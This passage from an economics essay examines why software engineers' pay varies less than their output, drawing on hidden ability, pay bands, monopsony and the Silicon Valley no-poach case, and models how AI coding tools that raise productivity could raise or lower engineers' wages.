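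In that example the star is only 1.5 times as productive, yet the third insight could be worth a great deal. A co-founder of Levels.fyi makes a similar point in The Economist, saying that AI companies see an engineer who can make better use of billions of dollars' worth of computing equipment as an investment worth tens of millions. If the equipment cost $5 billion, a 1% improvement would be worth $50 million.

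These researchers also have rival employers bidding for them. One recruiter told The Economist that only a few hundred people in the world have the right mix of skills, and the top companies mostly hire from one another. Those companies probably know a good deal about the people they bid for, unlike the employers who might bid for Ann.

None of this proves Rosen's explanation. Epoch AI concedes that it knows no good way to measure the quality of researchers, so nobody can check whether the differences in talent are really small. The packages also have other plausible explanations. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that a rival would otherwise have to repeat, and many of them manage teams. Laboratories that believe they are racing for an enormous prize may pay a lot for a slight advantage, or overestimate how much one person matters. I find Rosen's theory a persuasive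 explanation of why pay can differ more than ability, but we can't tell from the packages alone how much more.

### Founders and companies bought for their staff

A founder who writes a successful program owns part of the company that sells it, so the founder's income grows with the number of customers, as in Rosen's theory. No employer has to judge what the work is worth. Founders are therefore the clearest case of programmers who can earn hundreds of times the median.

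We mostly hear about the founders who succeed. Suppose a founder has a 5% chance of making $20 million after five years and otherwise makes nothing. The average result is $1 million, or $200,000 a year. An L4 engineer at Google earns more than that with far less risk. Successful founders' wealth also reflects some luck and a return on investment, so it is a poor measure of how much better they are at programming.

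When a large company buys a small one mainly to hire its engineers, the price can imply similar sums. If it pays $100 million for a company with ten engineers, that looks like $10 million each. But if investors own 60% of the company, the engineers share $40 million, and if they must stay four years to collect it, each gets $1 million a year on top of a salary. Part of the price may also be for the product or its customers. Unlike salaries, such a purchase lets the buyer pay for what a team achieved together without deciding how much each member contributed.

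### What employers think strong engineers are worth

Some employers say they pay good engineers much less than the engineers are worth. In Karat's *AI Is Making Top Engineers More Valuable as Companies Use Productivity Gains* (2026), 75% of technology leaders worldwide valued a strong engineer at at least three times that engineer's pay.

Karat sells technical interviewing services to employers, so it benefits if they believe that strong engineers are valuable and hard to find. The figure is also an opinion, and "worth" is vague. If the leaders meant the revenue an engineer helps to bring in, part of that revenue has to go to equipment, other staff and investors, as in the first section's example.

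If they meant marginal product, the answer is harder to reconcile with a competitive labour market, because rival employers who recognised such an engineer would bid up the engineer's pay.

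## Why is pay so much more equal than output?

Rival employers will bid up a strong engineer's pay only if they can tell that the engineer is strong, can put the same skills to equally good use, and are willing to compete. Any of these conditions can fail, and even when all three hold, an employer may keep colleagues' pay close together because staff would resent large differences.

Strong engineers produce roughly three times as much as weak ones, but salaries within one level at Google differ by about 1.4 to 1. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software company founder, suggested that output may differ by less than 3 to 1 inside a company because people far better than their colleagues tend to leave, either to work with other excellent programmers or to start a business. But that doesn't explain why companies pay the good engineers they keep so little extra.

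### Rivals can't see who is good

Spolsky's other answer was that extreme productivity may not be obvious. A company's accounts show when a salesman sells ten times as much as his colleagues. Cook took up this answer and pointed out that a programmer who sees how to avoid a month's work may be told "Good idea!" but seldom gets a raise.

An outsider knows even less. A rival has a CV, a job title and a few hours of interviews to go on, and some people interview better than they work. Suppose these signals are 30% reliable, so that 30% of the variance in how good applicants look reflects real differences between them and the rest is luck or polish. A sensible rival then moves its estimate only 30% of the way from the average towards what it sees:

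expected worth = average + reliability × (apparent worth − average)

If the average engineer is worth 1 and Ann looks worth 10, a rival employer should offer her 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7. A rival that offered 10 to everyone who looked that good would lose money, because most of them would turn out to be worth much less. If Ann really is worth 10 and her employer knows it from years of watching her, it only has to match the 3.7 and can keep the other 6.3.

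Under the same formula, someone who looks worth 0.2 gets an offer of 0.76, so pay is closer to the average at both ends, and the average is still 1. With a more realistic gap, an engineer who looks worth 3 would get an offer of 1.6. The 30% is an illustration, but the example shows that rational employers can compete hard for engineers and still pay very different ones nearly the same.

Ann is even worse off when her employer knows more about her than its rivals do. Greenwald (1986), in *Adverse Selection in the Labour Market*, pointed out that employers try hardest to keep their better workers, so less able workers are overrepresented among people who change jobs. For example, ten engineers might all look worth 3.7 to a rival, although five are worth 5.4 and five are worth 2. If the rival offers each of them 3.7, their employer matches the offer for the better five and lets the others go,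 so the rival pays 3.7 for people worth 2.

Rivals who understand this will offer less. If one of the good engineers would leave anyway, perhaps to move to another city, the rival gets six people worth 15.4 in total and can afford to pay about 2.6 each. The four good engineers who stay then earn 2.6 for work worth 5.4. Rivals will also suspect that anyone who wants to leave is someone their employer did not want to keep.

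*Job Assignments, Signalling, and Efficiency* (Waldman, 1984) models a labour market in which only a worker's current employer learns their ability directly, and other firms infer it from the worker's job. Wages then follow jobs more closely than ability, which fits Google's ladder, where an engineer's pay depends mainly on level. Employers also have a reason to keep good people in jobs that are too junior, because rivals would learn from a promotion whom to poach. In the model, this misplacement is less severe where workers have more skills that are useful only at their current firm, presumably because rivals then have less to gain by poaching them.

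If job changers are mostly people whose employers let them go, as Greenwald argued, their wages should grow more slowly after the move than those of similar people who stayed. Lang and Weinstein, in *A Test of Adverse Selection in the Market for Experienced Workers*, found little or no sign of this. In most of their estimates, job changers' wages grew faster, and the estimates consistently ruled out a large effect in the predicted direction. They studied experienced workers in general, so software could be an exception, but the effects of hidden ability ought to show up among people with a track record.

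Flat pay may also be a poor way to hide skilled workers from rival employers. *Informative Wages and Equality* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that workers care about pay net of effort, and that paying everyone alike leaves the most skilled worst off by that measure. They are then the easiest to poach, so the employer loses the people it meant to hide.

Both objections apply to the idea that the present employer knows who is good and conceals it. They are much weaker against a simpler possibility, that the employer doesn't know either. In that case it can't choose whom to keep, so job changers are no worse than anyone else, and pay is still compressed. In a 2009 Econlib post, the economist Arnold Kling endorsed an argument of this kind, that the managers who set salaries have rarely been developers and don't understand the work. He added that developers often don't understand the business,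 and that brilliant code for a bad idea is worth little.

Some of his readers worked in the industry and disagreed. One, who managed software development for a business with $15 million a year in sales, reported paying the top engineers about twice as much as ordinary ones and giving them all the interesting projects. Another described companies that use colleagues' reviews directly in setting raises. A third objected that if the best programmers produced ten times as much as the median programmer and earned only 20% more, somebody was ignoring an enormous profit opportunity.

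That last objection applies to every explanation in which employers make a mistake. Netflix did try to profit from underpaid talent, but a company can do that only if it can identify the talented people, and the signals aren't good enough for that. Where rivals can judge people, as with the top AI researchers, offers have risen to many times ordinary pay.

### Output that doesn't move with the person

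Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat are programmers' usual examples of extraordinary engineers. They built much of the software that lets Google spread its work over huge numbers of computers, including MapReduce, which lets an ordinary programmer run a calculation on thousands of machines at once. They were clearly worth many times an average engineer to Google. Yet by one account from inside the company, they don't write much more code than a competent mid-level engineer who knows the system well. They stand out for their choice of problems. They were also in the right place, since few companies were growing as fast as Google or needed computing systems that could handle such growth as badly. Their work at previous employers isn't talked about in the same way.

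An improvement that cuts computing costs by 1% saves $10 million a year at a company that spends $1 billion on computing, and $10,000 at one that spends $1 million. It may take the same skill and the same month of work at both. Most of the difference in savings comes from what the employer has, such as its computers, code and customers. The engineer can't take these to a rival, so a rival will pay only for what the engineer could do with the rival's assets.

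Knowledge of a particular company has the same effect. Over several years Ann learns which parts of the system break, whom to ask about them and which customers will complain. Suppose a third of her output depends on this knowledge, so that she produces 3 at her present company but would produce only 2 elsewhere. Rivals would then offer her at most 2.

That lowers Ann's pay, but not necessarily relative to Ben's. If Ben would also lose a third of his output by moving, he would go from 1 to 0.67 and the ratio would still be 3 to 1. This explains why pay is more equal than output only if the best engineers lose a larger share of their output when they move. They may well, because choosing the right problem takes more knowledge of a company than finishing a task already specified. The timed experiments on programmers can't settle this, since everyone in them worked on a small, unfamiliar problem.

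In a team, each person's contribution is hard even to define. Suppose a product earns $900,000 a year but would earn nothing if it lost its database specialist, its interface specialist or its designer. The marginal product of each is then $900,000, but the company can't pay all three that amount. Bargaining has to set their pay, because it can't be worked out from data on who did how much.

Bloesch, Larsen and Taska (2022) argue that this kind of dependence gives workers power. Workers have this power where a firm has distinct posts, where output suffers badly if one of them is empty, and where people learn the necessary skills on the job and can't take them elsewhere. Workers at more productive firms earn more, and the economists attribute at least half of that link to wage premia, which are larger where an empty post would cost the firm more. The only engineer who understands the billing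 system can ask for high pay because a newcomer couldn't take over right away.

An engineer whose skills are tied to one company has worse outside offers but may be harder to replace, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. Being hard to replace gives an engineer hold-up power, but that power belongs to whoever fills the post, however productive they are. If Ben understands the billing system, he gets the premium, even though Ann is three times as productive. Hold-up power can therefore raise engineers' pay without making it more proportional to output.

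Another weakness is that Amazon and Microsoft have enormous computing systems like Google's, so they could also use someone who saves 1% of computing costs. The three companies recruit from one another all the time. For engineers whose skills work at any very large company, dependence on the employer's assets explains why a small firm can't match their pay, but not why other very large companies don't match it.

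### Rank, fairness and pay bands

Employers may also compress pay because workers care how they compare with colleagues. Robert Frank set out the best-known version of this idea in *Are workers paid their marginal products?* (1984). He argued that people value ranking above their colleagues, which requires others to rank below them. Better workers therefore accept less than their marginal product in return for high rank, and weaker workers receive more than theirs for accepting low rank.

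Suppose Ann's marginal product is $300,000 a year and Ben's is $100,000. Ann would give up $50,000 a year to be the best engineer in her group, and Ben wants an extra $50,000 to be the weakest. Their employer pays Ann $250,000 and Ben $150,000, which still adds up to $400,000. Ann could earn $300,000 at a company where everyone was as good as she is, but she would no longer stand out, and Ben would earn only $100,000 among engineers at his level. Both prefer to stay, so Ann produces three times as much as Ben but earns only about 1.7 times as much.

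In this account Ann gives up some of her income for status, much as she might spend it on a house with a view, so nobody is cheating her. An engineer who doesn't care about rank would leave for the company of equals, so only people who think Frank's trade is worthwhile should stay. It would take a very strong taste for rank to shrink a gap of 3 to 1 to one of 1.4 to 1, and how many engineers value rank that highly is an open question.

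Resentment may be more common than pride. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026), a review of research on employers' power over wages, describes a study of an American retail chain whose formula for raises happened to give similar workers in the same shop different amounts. Whether workers quit depended strongly on how their pay compared with that of close colleagues, and little on how it compared with the wider market. In another study the review cites, workers in villages would accept lower wages when asked in private than when asked in public.

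Neither group resembles software engineers, but there is evidence from better-paid work. *Internal Versus Market Pay References in Knowledge Intensive Firms* (2024) compares how closely a person's pay follows the market and how closely it follows the average pay of equally skilled colleagues in other functions of the same firm. The two mattered equally for low-skilled workers, but for high-skilled workers, and in knowledge-intensive firms, pay followed colleagues' pay closely and hardly responded to the market. Software companies are among the most knowledge-intensive firms. The same pattern would appear if firms simply set pay by level, so the study shows that internal comparisons matter but not that resentment is the cause.

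Employers turn the concern for equal treatment into a rule with pay bands, which set a lowest and a highest salary for each level. A manager who wants to pay someone more than the maximum has to get them promoted. Frank, quoted by a reader of the Econlib post, wrote that private firms often use formulas based on things like age, training and experience, even when this produces pay "differences that sharply understate observable differences in productivity". He added that good performers gain mainly by moving up faster.

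A rule of this kind makes it hard to employ both Ann and Ben at the same level. Suppose an employer may not pay anyone at a level more than 1.4 times as much as anyone else at that level. If it pays Ben his full $100,000, it can offer Ann at most $140,000, and she may leave. If it offers Ann $280,000 to keep her, it must pay Ben at least $200,000 and loses $100,000 a year on him. It will do better to choose one of them, so some firms will pay well and hire only people like Ann, and others will pay modestly and hire people like Ben.

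Bands can therefore make pay more equal within each company while widening the pay gaps between companies. That fits the three tiers of employers that Gergely Orosz found. It also means that Ann can often raise her pay more by changing employers than by getting a better review.

Ali and Tran (2025) observed a similar pattern at Tunisian banks. In 2014 a national agreement between unions and employers raised the wage floors for each occupation, which narrowed the gap between high-skill and low-skill pay in some branches. Banks' total employment changed little, but young high-skill workers left, apparently by choice, for banks that paid more for skill. A survey confirmed that this group was particularly sensitive to pay compression.

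Concerns about fairness cannot keep pay close together for long, then, if good people can get other jobs and rivals recognise their ability. Fairness should matter most where output is hard to see. Ben may accept that a colleague who visibly does three times the work earns more, but he will resent a raise that seems to him based only on the manager's opinion. A manager who can't prove the difference in output will find it easier to pay them the same.

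### A steady salary as insurance

Engineers may also want level pay because it protects them from risk. Consider an engineer whose work brings in $300,000 in a good year and $100,000 in a bad one, with equal chances. Many people would rather have a guaranteed $190,000 than a gamble worth $200,000 on average, particularly if they have a mortgage. An employer with several hundred such engineers can guarantee that salary because their good and bad years roughly cancel out. It pays each of them $190,000, bears the risk and keeps an average of $10,000 per engineer as a kind of insurance premium.

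Engineers are often lucky or unlucky in the tasks they get, which is a good reason not to pay them by the feature. But much of that luck evens out over a year of different tasks, and the gap in output that remains is lasting. Insurance against luck is therefore no reason to pay Ann and Ben alike year after year.

Employers could in principle insure workers against low ability too. Graduates don't know how good they will turn out to be, so a cautious one might accept middling pay throughout their career to avoid the risk of low pay. But once Ann learns that she is good, she can leave for a better offer, and the employer is left insuring the people who turned out like Ben. The arrangement lasts only if something keeps her there, for example because rivals can't see how good she is.

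### Employers who can pay less than a worker is worth

The explanations so far concern how engineers differ, but employers may also pay everybody less than their marginal product because few people would leave over it. Caldwell and colleagues measure this market power by how readily staff come and go. Here, e is the percentage by which a firm's workforce changes when that firm alone changes its wage by 1%. In the textbook competitive market, e is infinite, and a firm that cut pay slightly would lose everyone. If e is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its staff.

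An employer that sets the most profitable wage for everyone doing a job will choose:

wage = marginal product × e / (1 + e)

With e at 4.5, the wage is 4.5/5.5, or 82%, of marginal product. If each engineer's marginal product is $100,000, the employer pays $81,800 and makes $18,200 on each. A 1% raise would attract 4.5% more engineers, adding about $820 in profit for each current engineer. But the current engineers would get the raise too, which costs about $820 each. The gain and the cost balance, so the employer can't increase its profit by paying more or less.

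The markdown, which is the gap between marginal product and the wage as a share of marginal product, is 18% here. Caldwell and colleagues divide the same gap by the wage, which gives 22%. The table applies the formula to Ann, whose marginal product is $300,000, and Ben, whose marginal product is $100,000.

| e | Share of marginal product paid | Ann earns | Ben earns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
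| 1 | 50% | $150,000 | $50,000 | 3:1 |
| 2 | 67% | $200,000 | $67,000 | 3:1 |
| 4.5 | 82% | $245,000 | $82,000 | 3:1 |
| infinite | 100% | $300,000 | $100,000 | 3:1 |

Market power can halve engineers' pay without changing the ratio between them. To narrow the gap, an employer must hold down the best engineers' pay by a larger proportion than the rest's, which it can do if the best are less ready to move. If e, which measures that readiness, is 2 for Ann and 4.5 for Ben, they earn $200,000 and $82,000, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. For this difference alone to reduce the ratio to 1.4 to 1, Ann's e would have to be about 0.6.

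That is lower than nearly all the evidence suggests. Most of the estimates that Caldwell and colleagues collected lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. They depend heavily on the method, averaging about 1.4 in studies of employers changing their wages and more than 4 in studies of firms whose sales suddenly grow. Caldwell and colleagues also warn against calculating the markdown directly from the formula, which assumes that the firm sets one wage, attracts people only through that wage, and has no other reason to pay well. A firm that pays more to get more effort will mark wages down less than the formula implies.

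*Bidding for Talent* (Roussille and Scuderi, 2026) estimates how much salary job candidates would give up for an employer they liked better. It uses records from Hired.com, a recruitment site on which companies approach candidates and name a salary before the interview. The records show every bid a candidate received and which ones the candidate pursued. The typical candidate was a software engineer in San Francisco with 11 years' experience who was asking for $139,000. The average candidate would give up about 12% of their asking salary to work for an employer that was markedly more attractive (by one standard deviation). Candidates also disagreed a good deal about which employers were attractive, and these differences in taste give companies power over pay.

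Roussille and Scuderi then tested which theory of pay-setting best matched the bids. Perfect competition matched them poorly. In the best-matching model, companies pay 19.5% less than marginal product on average, which corresponds to an e of about 4.1. They also found that companies did not offer less to candidates who were especially likely to want the job. If they had, the markdown would have been three percentage points larger for the keenest candidates than for the least keen.

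So even in a market where employers have a lot of information about each candidate, they seem to mark down everyone's pay by much the same proportion, as in the table, where the ratio doesn't change. But these are opening bids to strangers. An employer that has known Ann for six years, and knows that her children go to the local school, has a better idea of how unlikely she is to leave.

Evidence from other industries suggests that skilled people may be easier to hold. *Valuing Labor Market Power* (Seegmiller, 2025) estimates that paying workers less than their marginal product generated 20–25% of all capital income at listed American companies between 1991 and 2014. Productive firms' power over skilled workers is central to that result. In Seegmiller's 2021 draft, the most skilled workers had the lowest values of e, perhaps because more of their skills were specific to one firm. But the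 draft infers skill from pay, so an engineer whose pay had fallen far behind her output would count as less skilled than she was. The estimates therefore don't show whether Ann is less ready to move than a colleague on the same salary.

### The no-poach agreements

Between 2005 and 2009, some of the largest technology companies in Silicon Valley limited competition for engineers by secretly agreeing, mostly in pairs, not to recruit each other's staff. The companies were Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar. Chief executives and board members arranged the agreements, and some recruiting departments kept written lists of companies that were off limits.

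Steve Jobs of Apple wrote to Eric Schmidt of Google that he would be very pleased if Google's recruiters stopped approaching Apple's employees. Schmidt apologised and promised that the recruiter responsible would be fired within the hour, and Jobs replied with a smiley (Gibson 2021, *Policy Brief*).

A whistleblower prompted the Department of Justice to investigate in early 2009. The department brought a civil case, and the companies had to give up the agreements. Employees then brought a class action covering about 109,000 people. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled for $415 million in 2015, and the other companies for $20 million.

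Gibson estimated the agreements' effect on pay using salaries that employees had reported to Glassdoor. He compared people at the eight companies with people in similar jobs at other technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, before and after the agreements ended. Pay at the eight was about 5% lower while the agreements lasted, and the gap had closed by 2012. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) revises the figure to 5.6%. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at about $28,000 per worker over five years and at least $3.1 billion in total. The settlements came to $435 million, about 14% of the $3.1 billion.

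The estimate could be too high or too low. Glassdoor's salary data start in 2007, when the agreements already existed, so Gibson has no earlier period for comparison. Apple and Google also grew very fast after 2009 and might have raised pay faster than their rivals anyway, which would make the agreements look more harmful than they were. But the comparison companies may also have been able to pay less, because fewer firms were competing with them for staff. In the model in *No-Poach Agreements* (Gottfries and Jarosch, 2026), wages fall by almost 5% across the whole market when only two of ten local employers collude. If something similar happened in Silicon Valley, a comparison with Amazon and Microsoft understates how much the agreements lowered pay.

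We can't tell from Gibson's average whether the best engineers lost more than others, but there are two reasons to suspect they did. First, people who aren't looking for a job find out what rivals would pay when a recruiter calls, and recruiters mostly call people with good reputations. Second, Gibson found that stock bonuses were about 40% lower during the agreements, and at companies like Google much of the difference between ordinary and very high pay comes in shares. He had much less data on bonuses than on salaries, so the bonus finding is only suggestive.

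No one knows how common such collusion is, because it is illegal and firms try not to leave records of it. Court documents from this case do show which firms were likely to take part. *Collusion through Common Leadership* (Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager, 2025) found that when two companies began to share an executive or a board member, the probability that they colluded rose by 11 percentage points, to about nine times its usual rate. The NBER's *Overlap in Corporate Leadership Increases Collusion* reports that the probability reached about 16% two years after the overlap began.

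### Lower pay or more equal pay?

Some of these explanations imply lower average pay for engineers, and the difference goes to the employer. Others imply more equal pay among engineers, which may only move money from Ann to Ben. The table classifies each explanation under the simplest assumptions.

| Explanation | Average level of pay | Spread between engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can judge ability well | unchanged | narrower |
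| Only the present employer can judge ability | lower, mostly for the best | narrower |
| Output depends on the employer's code, team and customers | lower | narrower only if the best would lose a larger share by moving |
| Concern for rank and fairness, pay bands | roughly unchanged | narrower within a company, possibly wider between companies |
| Insurance | slightly lower | narrower |
| Employer market power | lower | unchanged if everyone is equally ready to move |
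| No-poach agreements | lower, by about 5.6% | unmeasured, probably narrower |

Market power has the best evidence in software, from Hired.com and the no-poach case, but on that evidence it mainly explains why pay is low compared with marginal product. The most convincing explanation for the narrow spread of pay combines several of the others. Employers can't measure output well enough to justify large pay differences to colleagues, so they pay by level, and rivals can't judge engineers well enough to bid the best ones away. Both parts are needed. If Ann's output were plain to everyone, a rival would offer her more than her pay band allows, and if employers didn't mind unequal pay, they would at least give large raises to the few people whose value nobody disputes.

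The distinction matters for remedies. A ban on no-poach agreements makes it easier for both Ann and Ben to get a better offer, but if it raises their pay by the same percentage, Ann will still earn only 1.4 times as much as Ben. A reliable public measure of what each engineer produces would instead raise Ann's pay and probably lower Ben's, and the employer's total wage bill might hardly change.

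## When a tool makes every engineer more productive, what decides their pay?

A tool that makes every engineer more productive raises their pay only if cheaper software leads customers to buy much more of it. If customers buy only a little more, engineers can earn less than before, even if each produces twice as much. How much pay changes also depends on how quickly people enter or leave the profession and on which parts of the job the tool takes over.

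### From one engineer with the tool to all of them

Suppose Ann works for herself, makes 10 features a year and sells each for $20,000, so she earns $200,000. She finds a tool that lets her make 20. Her extra features add very little to the software on sale, so the price stays at $20,000 and she earns $400,000. An employee could also claim much of the gain, but only if she could take the tool to a rival firm.

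Now every other freelancer buys the tool. Each has twice as many features to sell, and they undercut one another until the price of a feature falls to, say, $8,000. Ann earns $160,000, less than she did before the tool existed. If she gave it up, she would make only 10 features and earn $80,000.

In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described farmers as on a treadmill of this kind. The first farmers to use a better method earn what Weltagrarbericht, an international report on agriculture, calls a windfall profit. Their neighbours copy them, total output grows and the price falls, so the average farmer has to adopt the method to keep up. *Agricultural Product Prices and Farm Technological Change* (Godden, 1986) lists the conditions Cochrane relied on: new technology keeps arriving, each farm is too small to affect the price, people buy only a little more food when it gets cheaper,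 and output grows faster than demand.

Godden objected that a lower product price makes a new method less worth buying. Ann's tool adds 10 features a year, which are worth $200,000 to the first freelancer who buys it and $80,000 to the last. If the tool cost $100,000 a year, the last freelancers would not buy it, and the price of a feature would not fall so far. He also pointed out that British farm machinery became cheaper relative to farm products between 1950 and 1970, so farmers had a reason to buy it even though the prices of their products were falling.

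His objection weakens the claim that falling prices push people to adopt new tools, but not the claim that widespread adoption lowers prices. It is also weak for coding tools, which are cheap compared with an engineer's pay. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the cost of heavy use of AI agents at $500 to $2,000 a month per developer, or at most $24,000 a year.

### A formula for pay

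The freelancers' price of $8,000 was an assumption. A simple model of supply and demand can replace it. Suppose that firms compete until the price of software only just covers its cost, that engineers' pay is the only cost, and that a tool multiplies every engineer's output by A. Two numbers then determine the result:

- d is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases of software rise when its price falls by 1%.
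- s is the wage elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of engineers rises when pay across the whole profession rises by 1%.

Let w be the new pay and p the new price, each as a multiple of its old level, so w = 1.1 means a 10% raise.

1. Engineers' pay is the only cost, so each engineer earns what their output sells for. That makes w = A × p, or p = w/A.
2. Customers buy p^(−d) times as much software as before.
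3. The profession has w^s times as many engineers, who together make A × w^s times as much software.
4. Customers buy everything that engineers make, so (w/A)^(−d) = A × w^s.
5. Collecting the terms in w gives w^(d+s) = A^(d−1), and therefore:

w = A^((d−1)/(d+s))

The table shows what happens when a tool doubles output (A = 2) and s is 1.

| d | Pay | Price of software | Software sold | Number of engineers | Total spending on software |
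|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −21% | −60% | +59% | −21% | −37% |
| 1 | unchanged | −50% | +100% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 | +26% | −37% | +152% | +26% | +59% |

An engineer who earned $200,000 would earn about $252,000 if d were 2 and $159,000 if it were 0.5. The freelancers' treadmill is close to the d = 0.5 case.

Pay rises only if d is greater than 1, because everything customers spend on software in this model goes to engineers. Customers then spend more in total, and engineers share the extra money. When d is exactly 1, customers spend the same total as before for twice as much software, so they get the whole gain.

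As d grows very large, the exponent approaches 1, so pay nearly doubles when output doubles. Ann was in this situation when only she had the tool, because one freelancer can sell almost any amount at the going price.

### How much more software would people buy?

The d in the formula describes the whole market, and a single firm's experience is a poor guide to it. A company that halves its price may triple its sales, mostly by taking customers from rivals. When all companies halve their prices, those gains cancel out, and total sales grow only if people want more software than before.

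Suppose a hospital has a long list of software projects, 10 of which are worth doing at today's prices. If the price halves and 15 become worth doing, the hospital spends 25% less on software. If 30 become worth doing, it spends 50% more. So d depends on how many projects people have rejected as slightly too expensive.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) gives reasons to expect many such projects. It applies the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. Cheaper development would make it worthwhile to build many applications that nobody would have paid for at the old cost, and AI agents could also adapt existing software as needs change. But the paper treats the size of this expansion as an open empirical question that productivity gains alone can't answer. Demand for some software is also limited, since a firm with a working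 payroll system won't buy another just because the price has halved.

Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as new devices or new industries that need software. The formula compares pay with what it would have been without the tool, so growing demand can hide a loss. If d is 0.5, s is 1 and the tool doubles each engineer's output, customers would have to want 41% more software at every price for pay to stay the same. Engineers would see flat pay and might conclude that the tool had not hurt them, but they would have had a raise without it.

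### What changes when the market is less simple

Suppose half the price of software pays for servers, sales staff and support, which the tool doesn't make cheaper. Doubling engineers' output then lowers the price by only 25% at the old rate of pay. With d at 2, customers buy 78% more software, but each unit needs half as much engineering, so firms need 11% fewer engineers and pay falls. For pay to rise, d would have to be above about 2.4. The smaller the engineers' share of the cost, the more strongly sales have to respond to price for engineers to gain.

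Some firms can also charge more than their costs because customers can't easily switch to a rival. If such a firm always adds the same percentage to its cost, its price falls in proportion to the cost, and pay changes as it would under full competition. If the firm instead keeps its price the same, the saving goes to profit, customers have no reason to buy more, and the firm needs only half as many engineers. In the extreme case where every firm did this and s was 1, pay would fall by half and half of the engineers would leave the profession.

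Engineers may win back part of that profit by bargaining. Suppose pay elsewhere has fallen from $200,000 to $159,000, and an employer with a strong product makes $100,000 a year more per engineer than before. If its engineers claim a tenth of the extra profit, they earn $169,000. A tenth is near the top of the range implied by the firm-level studies that Card and colleagues surveyed. To get back to $200,000, the engineers would have to claim 41%. Bargaining thus explains why some companies can pay well while pay falls across the profession, but it probably can't make up for a large fall in what other employers offer.

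It also takes years to train an engineer, and experienced engineers don't readily leave the profession, so s is close to zero at first and grows later. The table shows how pay changes for different values of s when output doubles.

| | Nobody enters or leaves (s = 0) | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | −50% | −21% | −7% |
| d = 2 | +41% | +26% | +12% |

Pay losses and gains are therefore largest soon after a tool spreads, and they shrink as engineers leave for better-paid work or more people join the field for its higher pay. In RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, Carpena and Galle reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy. If people can change occupation easily, other occupations absorb part of the shock; otherwise, the workers most exposed to the technology bear most of it.

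Their simulation also gives a more hopeful result, with language models raising average real income by 8.7% and real pay in every occupation, though least for scientific technicians and administrative staff. The formula leaves out this wider benefit because it covers only the market for software, and engineers also buy other things that AI may make cheaper. But the estimate is rough, because Carpena and Galle took productivity gains measured in experiments with management consultants and scaled them to other jobs.

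When demand for engineers falls, employers could lay off staff and leave vacancies unfilled well before any fall in the pay of engineers who keep their jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) criticises basic models for assuming that workers who lose their tasks move straight into other work at lower pay. In practice, employers seldom cut salaries, and people spend time unemployed while they look for a job that fits their skills.

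### Tools that take over part of the job

The analysis so far assumes a tool that makes engineers faster at everything. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) distinguish between a better drill, which makes a worker faster at drilling, and a robot that does the welding. For the drill, their result is almost the same as the formula with s at zero, plus a term for the growth of the whole economy. Pay can fall if the economy can't easily use more of the task in place of others, and most of the benefit then goes to workers who didn't get the better tool. They consider this the realistic case, but their evidence covers broad groups of American workers, so it doesn't show that d is below 1 for software.

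For the welding robot, they use the task approach, which treats production as a set of tasks and asks whether people or machines do each one. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, identify three effects of new technology on the demand for labour:

- the displacement effect, when machines take over tasks that people used to do;
- the productivity effect, when lower costs increase output and with it the demand for people in the remaining tasks;
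- the reinstatement effect, when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

They combine these effects in a simple identity:

total pay = value added × labour share

Suppose a firm has $300,000 of value added per engineer and pays each engineer $200,000, a labour share of 67%. A tool then takes over some of the engineers' tasks and lowers the labour share to 50%. If value added rises by 20%, to $360,000 per original engineer, the firm's total pay falls to $180,000 per original engineer. If value added rises by 50%, to $450,000, total pay rises to $225,000.

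A tool that saves only a little money is worse for workers than one that saves a lot, because it displaces them without increasing output much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such tools "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. They estimate that new tasks made up for displacement in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but that over the next 30 years displacement was about twice as strong as the effect of new tasks.

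*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* applies this approach to coding tools, which displace routine, clearly specified coding and make architecture and judgement more valuable. Junior developers and offshore teams are the most exposed because they do most of the routine work. Engineers also have new tasks, such as checking an AI agent's code and writing its instructions, which takes 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature. These tasks keep engineers employed, but they are only partly new, since engineers always had to decide what a program should do and whether it worked.

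Engineers who code faster don't necessarily spend more of their day coding. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) shows that people who get better at a task spend more time on it only if doing more of it can make up for doing less of something else. If every feature needs a fixed amount of design and review, engineers who code twice as fast will spend a larger share of their time on those two tasks.

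The task approach misses the ways tasks affect one another, according to Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026). For example, engineers learn how a system works partly by writing its routine code. If a tool writes that code, they may become worse at designing changes to the system.

### Which skills stay scarce

When a tool takes over half of a job, pay may rise or fall depending on which half it is. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that a worker must be able to do all the tasks in a job that machines don't. The hardest of these tasks keeps other people out, which is why the job pays well. If a tool takes over the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder on average, fewer people can do it, and pay rises. If a tool takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do what is left, and pay falls.

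Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over routine tasks from two kinds of American clerk. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the difficult problem-solving. Their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks lost the calculations and record-keeping and kept the counting and shelving. Their average real wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

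The same pattern held across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson measured the expertise each task required by counting the rare, specialised words in its description. Where a job's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by about 18%.

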